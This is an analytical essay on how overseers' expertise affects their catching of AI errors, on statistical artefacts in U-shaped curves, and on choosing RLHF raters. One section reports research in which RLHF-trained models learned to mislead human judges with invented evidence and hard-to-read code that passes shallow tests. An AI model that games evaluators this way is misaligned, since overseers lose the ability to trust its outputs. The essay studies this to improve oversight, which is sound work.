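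Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped necessary readings and one had understood the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. The other four had opened every reading they needed but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". An employer who counted how many readings an overseer opened would have rated these four as careful.

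Seeing an AI fail may help less when people can't verify its answers. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants did four practice questions with explanations of the right answers, and the AI was wrong on two of them. These participants became better at judging their own scores, but accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes may have made this group less willing to rely on it, but they switched to its answers about as often as before (48% of the time, against 47%). Some of them had probably just been lucky in the first round, which would explain part of the drop.

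System experience could produce a hump of its own, because failures of a reliable system take time to turn up. If a share *e* of outputs are wrong and a person notices a share *k* of the wrong ones, the chance of having noticed no failure after *n* outputs is

$$(1 - e \times k)^n$$

If 1% of outputs are wrong, someone who notices every error has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 50 outputs, but only a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. A newcomer may be wary, someone with a few weeks' experience may have seen only correct outputs, and a veteran has probably seen an error. But someone who notices only one error in five still has a 55% chance of noticing none in 300 outputs. People who know little about the subject may therefore use a system for months and learn mainly to trust it. None of these experiments tested this prediction, but it suggests that subject expertise affects what people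 learn from using an AI as well as how they judge each output.

The evidence for each kind of expertise is as follows:

| Kind of expertise | Shape found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | People mostly catch more errors with each step up, though some studies suggest that the most skilled lose most from a flawed tool | Moderate. Several medical experiments agree, but most were small and few included true novices |
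| AI knowledge | Switching to the AI's answer rises and then falls (Horowitz and Kahn). Overconfidence rises with self-rated literacy, with no reported fall (Fernandes and colleagues) | Moderate for reliance, since the main survey was large. Weak for catching errors, which neither study measured directly |
| System experience | Monitoring declines while a reliable system keeps working (Bailey and Scerbo). People who have seen a failure check more and follow less bad advice (Manzey and colleagues) | Moderate for the benefit of seeing a failure, which comes from a randomized experiment. Weaker for the decline, which did not appear in every experiment |

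## How to tell a real curve from a statistical artefact

Much of the case that trust in AI peaks among people with middling knowledge rests on curves that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to their aircraft survey. A fitted curve can bend downwards where the data do not. Other common methods, such as scoring skill and benefit on the same cases or sorting people into three groups, can also create a false pattern or hide a real one.

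### Why a squared term does not prove a reversal

Researchers who expect a rise and a fall usually fit a quadratic regression:

$$y = a + b_1x + b_2x^2$$

Here *x* is expertise and *y* is the behavior of interest, such as how often people switch to an AI's answer. If *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at −*b*₁/(2*b*₂) and then falls. A statistically significant *b*₂ shows only that a curve fits better than a straight line. Researchers often take it as proof of the fall, but a relationship that climbs and then levels off is also curved.

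Suppose that people at five levels of AI knowledge switch as follows, with no decline at any point:

| Level of knowledge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual switching rate | 10% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Best-fitting quadratic | 11% | 18% | 22% | 23% | 21% |

The quadratic has to bend sharply to fit the jump between the first two levels. It can't then go flat, so it turns down at the top of the scale.

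Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a published study of AI and creativity. In 188 worker–supervisor pairs, the workers rated their own AI use on a seven-point scale and the supervisors rated the workers' creativity. In a quadratic fit, creativity rose with AI use and then fell. But 38% of the workers scored below 2 and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more, so the light users mostly determined the shape of the curve. When Simonsohn removed the workers who scored below 2, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

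### The two-lines test

A better test fits one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values. It finds a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, tried an early version on a claim that sports teams can have too much talent. The original study had reported that performance rose and then fell as talent increased in both basketball and soccer. In the retest, the falling slope was significant for basketball (*p* = 0.026) but not for soccer (*p* = 0.53).

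That version split the data at the quadratic's peak. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, later found in simulations that this was the worst of the methods he tested for choosing the break. His replacement, the "Robin Hood" procedure, moves the break to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence. The lines don't have to meet, because forcing them to would let data on one side affect the slope on the other. When he applied the test to the creativity study, the reversal was not significant (*p* = 0.81).

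*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2010) had already proposed a stricter test than checking *b*₂, but it still relies on a quadratic. Simonsohn objects that such tests are valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. For example, if *y* is the logarithm of *x*, *y* never stops rising as *x* increases, but a quadratic test can still find a peak.

A reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which the two-lines test gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the break than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise. *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences in a Large, International Sample* points out that the available version doesn't work with multilevel models, which researchers often use when each person gives several answers. A simple way round this is to calculate one catch rate per person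 and run the test on those rates.

### Where Horowitz and Kahn's curve turns

Horowitz and Kahn tested their theory with a quadratic and do not report a two-lines test. In their preprint's regression table, the coefficients for the AI background index are 1.289 and −1.547, with standard errors of 0.483 and 0.653. They put the peak at

$$\frac{1.289}{2 \times 1.547} \approx 0.42$$

Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.313, so for most of the sample the fitted curve only rises. If scores were normally distributed with the reported mean of 0.23 and standard deviation of 0.15, only about one person in ten would score above the fitted curve's peak.

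The coefficients also make it possible to work out the switching rate at any score. The model predicts log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Starting from the reported 20% at a score of 0, the fitted curve gives:

| AI background score | Fitted switching rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.20 (median) | 23% |
| 0.31 (third quartile) | 24% |
| 0.42 (peak) | 25% |
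| 0.86 (highest observed) | 19% |
| 1.00 (highest possible) | 16% |

The reported 16% is therefore the estimate for a perfect score. At the highest score in the data, the estimate is 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. This removes most of the reason to think that the best-informed people were more averse to AI than the least informed.

These calculations are from the 2023 preprint, and the version published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024 may have slightly different coefficients. The curve for quiz scores has a similar weakness because it also ends at a perfect score, which hardly anyone achieved.

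The raw averages give the theory more support. They peak near 0.2 and then decline, which a simple plateau would not explain. But unlike the fitted curve, they are not adjusted for country, age or education. The two also cover different people, since the regression includes only 26,214 of the roughly 39,900 rounds with AI advice, apparently because some respondents did not answer questions about their politics or their attitudes to AI. If people who answered "don't know" about AI tended to be those who knew least, the regression left out many of the novices the theory is about.

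A two-lines test on the existing data would help show whether the decline is real. If the break fell near 0.2, about half of the respondents would be on the falling side, enough for a fairly powerful test. If it fell near 0.42, the evidence for a decline would come from a small minority of respondents.

### Regression to the mean

Another artefact, regression to the mean, arises when researchers use the same answers to measure people's skill and to work out how much an AI helped them. A test score depends partly on skill and partly on luck. The highest scorers have usually been lucky as well as good, and since luck does not carry over, they tend to score closer to the average next time. The lowest scorers tend to improve for the same reason.

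Imagine 300 overseers with exactly the same skill, each of whom gets 60 out of 100 decisions right on average. In an unaided test, luck gives 100 of them a score of 50, another 100 a score of 60 and the rest a score of 70. They then take a similar test with an AI tool that has no effect at all:

| Unaided score | Average score with the tool | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
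| 70 | 60 | −10 |

The tool appears to rescue weak overseers and harm strong ones, although there are no weak or strong overseers and the tool does nothing.

Real overseers do differ in skill, which makes the effect smaller. Let *r* be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in skill. Someone's expected score on a second test is then the average plus *r* times their original distance from it, plus whatever the tool really adds. Subtracting the first score gives

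$$\text{apparent benefit} = \text{true benefit} - (1 - r)(\text{first score} - \text{average})$$

If *r* is 0.7, a person who first scored 10 points above average will appear to lose 3 points because of a useless tool.

The remedy is to measure skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, as Yu and colleagues did with their radiologists. Otherwise, regression to the mean can easily make AI appear to harm the most skilled people. It is less likely to make people of middling skill appear to do worst, because it pushes results for the least and most skilled in opposite directions and leaves the middle about where it was. It also cannot explain Horowitz and Kahn's hump, since they measured AI background with separate questions, not the aircraft task.

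### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

Some critics think that regression to the mean also explains much of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Researchers usually look for the effect by dividing people into quarters by test score, then comparing people's estimates of their rank with their actual rank in each quarter. If everyone guessed their rank at random, the average guess in each quarter would be around the 50th percentile, but the actual average would be the 12.5th percentile in the bottom quarter and the 87.5th in the top. The weakest people would seem very overconfident and the strongest very underconfident, even though everyone guessed in the same way.

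Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala argued in The Psychologist that statistical artefacts produce the pattern and that good and poor performers do not differ in self-insight. Dunning (2022) replied in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that the effect survives better methods. In one study he cites, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their predicted and actual exam results. The effect shrank but did not disappear. He also gives an example that involves no ranking. Of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of those 36 realised it before they saw a video of their performance. After watching it, 17 did.

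*Skill and self-knowledge* supports part of each side's case. It measured skill on a separate block of trials and still found that less skilled people overestimated themselves more. But differences in how well people could judge their own answers contributed almost nothing to this pattern, contrary to Kruger and Dunning's original explanation. Using separate trials also doesn't remove every artefact, because people's self-estimates are noisy too.

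Dunning points out that the misjudgments are real whatever causes them, and that may be all someone choosing overseers needs to know. If weak candidates overrate themselves, asking them how good they are is a bad way to choose overseers, whether the cause is poor self-insight or noisy guessing.

The "beginner's bubble" is less vulnerable to this criticism. Sanchez and Dunning tracked the average confidence and accuracy of people learning a task and did not sort them by score, so regression to the mean could not have created the gap they found.

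### How groups hide or create a dip

Most of the medical studies sorted people into a few bands of experience, and the choice of bands can hide a dip. Suppose overseers catch 50% of errors in their first two years, 40% in the next three and 60% after that. A study that put everyone with less than five years' experience into one band would show the catch rate rising from about 45% to 60%, with no dip. The eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues had a single band for doctors with up to five years' experience, which would have combined Sanchez's cautious new doctors with the more dangerous ones who have stopped asking for help.

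Putting people in the wrong group has a similar effect. Suppose novices, intermediates and experts really catch 60%, 40% and 80% of errors, and a skill test misplaces some of them. It puts a fifth of the novices and a fifth of the experts in the middle group, and it puts a fifth of the intermediates in each of the others. If the groups are the same size, the measured catch rates are:

| | True catch rate | Measured catch rate |
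|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 56% |
| Intermediates | 40% | 52% |
| Experts | 80% | 72% |

A 20-point dip has shrunk to 4 points, which a small study would almost certainly miss.

Years in post are a particularly rough measure of skill. One radiologist may read several times as many mammograms a year as another, and someone with 15 years' experience may have spent few of them on the task in question. Departures can also create a false mid-career dip in skill. If hospitals promote their best mid-career staff into management, those who remain will look worse than the newcomers, even though nobody's skill has declined. If the weakest staff leave after ten years, the veterans will look better than the middle group without having learned anything.

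Small samples create dips by chance. Suppose novices truly catch 50% of errors and intermediates 55%, and a study collects 30 independent judgments from each group, the number each group gave on the false alarms in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues. The intermediates would score below the novices in about 30% of such studies. Even if novices, intermediates and experts were equally good at catching errors, the intermediates would come last in about a third of studies.

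### How many judgments a study needs

The standard formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of independent judgments that each group needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For catch rates of 20% and 25%, the formula gives about 1,090 judgments of wrong outputs per group. A larger dip requires far fewer judgments, about 170 per group for catch rates of 45% and 60%.

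The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues allows a direct comparison. When the AI was wrong, its two less experienced groups were right about 20% and 25% of the time. Each figure comes from 132 judgments (11 readers on 12 mammograms), about an eighth of what the formula requires. So the study could not show whether the middle group was slightly better than the inexperienced readers, slightly worse or the same.

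Even 1,090 is too few when each person gives several judgments, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A careless overseer who misses one error will probably miss others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of judgments by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgments. With 12 wrong outputs each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1. Each group then needs about 2,290 judgments, or 191 people.

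A dip means that intermediates do worse than both novices and experts, so a study has to detect two differences. If it has 80% power for each comparison, its chance of detecting both is lower. Raising the power of each to 90% guarantees at least 80% for the pair. If both differences were 20% against 25%, this would take about 1,460 independent judgments per group, or 256 people per group after the same adjustment, which is about 770 people across the three groups.

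### A study that could settle the question

The emissions tables that Beck and colleagues used would suit such a study, since members of the public can follow the on-screen rules and professional accountants already know many of them. Researchers could recruit people across that range and first give everyone two tests, one on emissions tables without AI and one on how AI systems work and fail. They could then vary people's experience with the system by randomly assigning how many outputs each person practises on. This would separate the three kinds of expertise without relying on job titles or years in post.

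Participants would next judge a new set of tables, so that luck on the first test could not affect the results. Each person would judge 60 outputs, 12 wrong and 48 right, so that researchers could measure catch and false alarm rates and use them to calculate *d′*. Recording which rows people opened would give some idea of whether they had checked. Another group, chosen at random, would fill in the same tables without AI, to show how much of the experts' advantage came from knowing the subject and how much from being harder to sway.

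An error rate of 20% is higher than that of many real systems, and it might make people more alert. At 5%, each person would have to judge 240 outputs to see 12 errors. This would cost more but come closer to the conditions in which people grow complacent.

Before collecting data, researchers should commit to a two-lines test, the method for setting the break, and the variables they will control for. The creativity study shows why. Its preregistered plan included a quadratic term but didn't specify the control variables, and Simonsohn notes that the squared term was not significant without them (*p* = 0.14).

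If the catch rate first fell and then rose with AI knowledge, both significantly, Horowitz and Kahn's theory would hold for errors as well as for switching. If *d′* rose throughout, the initial fall would be due to a reluctance to object among people with middling knowledge. A catch rate that rose steadily with scores on the emissions test would support the medical researchers' view, provided the first slope was estimated precisely enough to rule out a dip large enough to matter in practice. If strong performers on the first set of tables lost the most accuracy to wrong advice on the second, expertise would have hurt performance in a way that regression to the mean could not explain.

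## Choosing the raters whose judgments train AI models

AI developers have to hire raters without knowing how expertise affects the number of AI errors people miss. They can pay many ordinary people, a few experts or some mixture. This choice matters more than choosing who checks finished work, because a model learns from the errors its raters miss.

### How a missed error becomes a training signal

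Suppose raters compare two answers to a medical question, a correct but hedged one and a confident but wrong one that cites an invented statistic. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 points higher, because in the usual formula the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40.

When developers train the original model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for changing its behavior too much. The whole process is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the training worked perfectly, it would change the odds of the wrong answer as follows:

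$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{share preferring the wrong answer}}{\text{share preferring the right answer}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* at 0.1, a narrow majority of raters can largely determine which answer the model gives. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a model that used to give it 10% of the time would end up giving it 87% of the time. If only 40% prefer it, that figure would fall to 0.2%.

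In real training, a reward model is rarely given the same question twice, so it learns general features that raters liked, such as a confident tone or a supporting statistic. This can spread the harm to other subjects, where the AI model being trained may also start inventing statistics.

### Models that became better at convincing people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

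For the stories, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired ten computer science and engineering students, who had ten minutes each time and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two AI models. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs. The catch rates below cover cases where the model was wrong both before and after training:

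| Task and source of reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 59% | 35% | 6.0 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 53% | 30% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% | 14.3 |

After the models were trained, people approved more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The story model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed all the tests people thought to run. The raters had not become lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

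Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the story experiment's code and found serious faults, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens (a few hundred words) of each story, too little to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the story. When they fixed these faults in the Chatbot Arena version and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had originally stayed at about 50%.

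Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also tested the newer model with the faults put back. Accuracy barely rose above guessing, but it did not fall, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original set-up. Missing text therefore explains much of the model's failure to learn the right answers, though it may not be the only reason the original model learned to mislead. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

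The experiment by Wen and colleagues still shows that people can become much worse at catching a model's errors after the model is trained, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The faulty set-up does resemble a real problem, though. A reward model that is not given the story can only reward an argument for sounding right, and a rater who does not know the subject is in much the same position.

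### The case for many ordinary raters

Most labelling is easier than this, and ordinary people often do it well. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative each was overall. Ten workers rated each headline, and the 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total.

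A single expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts at 0.60. One worker's ratings correlated less strongly, but the average of four workers' ratings reached 0.61. The number of workers needed to match an expert varied from two for anger to nine for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear.

The workers' ratings were also good training data. Snow and colleagues built a simple program that learned to predict the ratings of new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, it did better on average when trained on one worker's rating per headline than on one expert's. They suggest this is because several workers contributed to each training set, so no one person's habits dominated it.

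Workers differ a lot in quality, however, and a simple vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already found a way to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. They developed it for patient records, where the true answer is often unknown. Applied to raters judging whether AI outputs are right or wrong, it works like this:

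1. Guess whether each output is right, for example by taking a majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's judgments with the guesses, to estimate how often that rater passes wrong outputs and rejects right ones.
3. Use these error rates to work out again how likely each output is to be right, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If a rater is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, with accuracy *p*, the weight of that rater's vote is

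$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and can outvote five people who are right 60% of the time, who each have a weight of 0.41. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. Snow and colleagues used the same kind of weighting, but measured their workers' accuracy against a sample of expert answers. This weighting made the combined labels about four percentage points more accurate than a simple vote on one task and three on another.

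It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any of the answers. The information comes from how often raters agree. If two raters make their mistakes independently, and *a* is the share of outputs on which they agree, then

$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose Carla and Dev agree on 74% of outputs, Carla and Eve on 58%, and Dev and Eve on 56%. Accuracies of 90% for Carla, 80% for Dev and 60% for Eve fit these figures exactly.

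Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit the pattern of agreement just as well, because three people who are usually wrong produce the same pattern as three who are usually right. Starting from a majority vote leads the method to the solution in which raters are usually right, since it means assuming that most raters do better than chance.

### When most raters make the same mistake

That assumption is reasonable for headlines, which nobody wrote to fool the raters. It is less safe for answers from a model that has learned what raters like. The table shows how often the majority is right when raters judge independently:

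| Chance that each rater is right | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Adding raters helps when each is right more than half the time. If persuasive errors lower each rater's accuracy to 40%, adding raters makes the result worse, and a very large panel is almost always wrong.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the AI model moved individual raters from above 50% accuracy at catching errors to below it. In the first version of the story task, they caught 59% of errors before the training and 35% afterwards. If every error had been equally hard to spot and the raters had judged independently, a majority vote of 11 raters would have caught 73% before and 15% afterwards. Some errors are more obvious than others, so the change would probably have been smaller.

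Dawid and Skene's method cannot correct for errors that most raters miss. Suppose a fifth of a model's outputs contain errors that only one rater, an expert, notices. She disagrees with the others on those outputs, so the method estimates that she is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives her judgments less weight. It also uses a single set of error rates for each rater across all subjects, so it cannot identify someone who is unreliable in general but knows a lot about tax law.

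*REALM* (2026) provides some direct evidence that voting can discard good information. It compared ways of training language models on labels from crowd workers of uneven quality. On a dataset about toxic comments, where unreliable workers dominated the vote, models trained on majority labels reached 66.6% accuracy, while models trained on all the individual labels, including the mistaken ones, reached 70.8%. The paper's own method, which estimates each worker's reliability during training, did best on all three datasets with uneven workers. It made no difference on a fourth, where trained raters were about equally good.

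### What experts add

If ordinary raters share a blind spot, a few people without it may be more useful than a crowd. In conversations that researchers checked for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), two users chose the answer with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. These are only anecdotes, but in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), five of the ten researchers who assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers raised the concern that plausible mistakes would mislead non-experts.

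Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how often crowd workers and screened experts disagree, using a dataset in which two of each had judged every pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The workers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% the two groups picked opposite winners. The true rate of opposite verdicts is probably higher, since raters tend to agree on easy cases.

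Despite the disagreement, both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models in the dataset. Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of at least two models in 86% of ten-model rankings. A reward model is more vulnerable to the disagreement than a ranking is, because it learns from individual comparisons. Three language models that Jha tested as judges also agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the crowd's preferences.

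None of this shows that the experts were right. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, though presumably in many of these one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Experts and general readers also disagreed about fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 experts from leading creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages by human writers and AI models, all imitating well-known authors. When the models were given only instructions and examples, the reported odds imply that the experts judged the AI passage better written in about 27% of comparisons, and the general readers in about 57%. A developer who used only the general readers' judgments would have trained the model to keep writing in ways the experts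 disliked.

The trained readers disliked the AI passages partly because of clichés and other habits of AI writing. The researchers then trained a model on each author's complete works, which removed most of these habits. The trained readers now preferred the AI passage 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The writing may have improved. But if experts catch faults partly by recognising the style that usually goes with them, they may catch fewer when training removes the style without fixing the faults.

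Some expert disagreement will not go away with better raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is often the minimum acceptable. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores would train a model to follow an approach that none of them uses.

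Expert answer keys also contain plain mistakes. In one task, Snow and colleagues asked workers to say what kind of president a sentence referred to. The expert key marked the president in "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today" as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. A developer who used the key to screen workers would have marked down those nine and rewarded the one who made the same mistake.

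The case for experts is therefore strongest when an answer is right or wrong for reasons that most people do not know. It is weaker for matters of taste or professional judgment, where a developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes from users of AI search tools, treats the person who asked a question as the proper judge of its answer. Excluding ties, three experts agreed with those users' choices 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

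Experts are also expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, researchers paid specialists $250 an hour and still had trouble getting them to agree. They told the specialists to look for omissions as well as errors and to focus on major ones. But *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that many reward models already judge better than cheaper, non-expert raters, so only the best human judgments can improve them.

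Giving raters more information can narrow the gap. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from people who saw only a conversation and two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When the same people also had guidelines and notes on what a good answer needed, their labels improved it by 1.1 points. An AI critic that points out possible flaws might also help, but raters may defer to it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model influenced crowd workers' labels on subjective questions, and left open whether experts would resist them better.

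### How laboratories have screened raters

OpenAI described how it chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of six out of seven for the written replies, though they did not apply these cutoffs rigidly.

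Scoring candidates by their agreement with the researchers' labels selects people who judge as the researchers do. That makes sense if the aim is to apply the researchers' standards to more answers than they could read themselves. But as a test of catching errors, it can be no better than the labels, because a candidate who spotted a mistake the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Apart from banning a few workers whose work was very poor, they did not filter by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Someone can hold a sophisticated conversation about a subject without being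 able to tell when the answers are wrong, so this method could easily favor people with moderate expertise.

More recent documents can be less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, that crowd workers hired through outside platforms choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. The passage commits Anthropic to using platforms that pay fairly and keep workers safe, but it does not describe how anyone tests whether the workers are good at the job.

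A developer that relies on a platform's expertise labels may pay for expertise the raters don't have. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the platform did not make clear that "expertise" meant knowledge of linguistics.

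Screening raters can also change what a model learns about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers from a dataset on harmful content, which reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters are not necessarily accurate, since someone who always prefers the more confident answer will be very consistent even when that answer is wrong.

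### A minimum qualification and a dip in the middle

None of these labelling studies tested moderately skilled people as a separate group. Jha compared two groups, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues. Wen and colleagues tested only people with relevant experience, and note that more or less capable raters might have given different results. The pronoun study had three groups, but they did not form a scale from novice to expert.

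This matters because developers often select raters by setting a minimum, such as a degree in the subject or a pass mark on a test. If the catch rate rises steadily with expertise, any minimum improves the workforce. If it dips in the middle, a minimum that excludes only novices can make the workforce worse. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Catch rate | Share of all applicants | Share of those who meet the minimum |
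|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Intermediates | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Experts | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| **Average catch rate** | | **51.5%** | **48%** |

The average falls by only 3.5 points, but that takes it from above 50% to below. If a developer picked 11 people at random for each output and they judged independently, the majority would catch about 54% of errors without the minimum and 45% with it. With these catch rates, the minimum lowers the average whenever intermediates make up more than 62.5% of those who pass. That is quite likely, since experts are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Restricting the job to experts would raise the catch rate to 80%, but the developer would have to turn away nine out of ten applicants.

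The catch rate is not the whole story, because intermediates might also reject fewer correct outputs than novices do. And many raters only choose between two answers, where someone who trusts AI too much has no reason to trust one more than the other. In signal detection theory, the share of such choices that a person gets right depends only on sensitivity, provided the person does not favor whichever answer comes first or second:

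$$\text{share right} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The invented novices, intermediates and experts from the first section had *d′* values of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, yet the intermediates had the lowest catch rate. If the three groups compared pairs of answers instead, they would choose correctly 71%, 80% and 92% of the time. The dip disappears because it came entirely from the intermediates' reluctance to object.

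A dip caused by failing to check would remain. A rater who trusts both answers may look nothing up and pick the one that reads better. If the wrong answer is more polished, the rater will choose correctly only by checking and finding the error. The chance of success is then *c* × *d*, as in the earlier model of checking, so a very trusting intermediate could again do worse than a novice.

An entry test made up of ordinary comparisons would not reveal this weakness, because in most of them the better answer probably also reads better. Developers would have to include pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished, and see which raters still choose the right one.

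## Choosing overseers for AI that knows more than they do

As models make fewer obvious mistakes, the ones that remain take more skill to find. Expertise therefore depends partly on how a person compares with the system they are checking. As models improve, a rater whose skill stays the same can go from expert to intermediate, and eventually to novice. They may pass a developer's entry test this year and fail a similar one next year.

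How far AI has caught up with experts depends on the field. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of datasets for testing how well people and models find errors in reasoning, reported that the best models of early 2025 already matched or beat its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. But in *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours assessing models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions, and even the best model fell short of the standard the work requires. An experienced executive is therefore still an expert relative to those models, while a mathematician who checks worked solutions may already be closer to an intermediate.

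### What each view predicts

Elo, the rating system that chess players use, gives a simple way to picture the slide. Suppose each overseer has a rating for skill and each error has a rating for difficulty. The chance that a check reveals the error is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{difficulty} - \text{skill})/400}}$$

An overseer who checks everything finds half of the errors that match her own rating and about 91% of those rated 400 points lower. Here are three overseers with invented ratings:

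| Overseer | Errors rated 1000 | Errors rated 1400 | Errors rated 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (1000) | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Intermediate (1300) | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| Expert (1600) | 97% | 76% | 24% |

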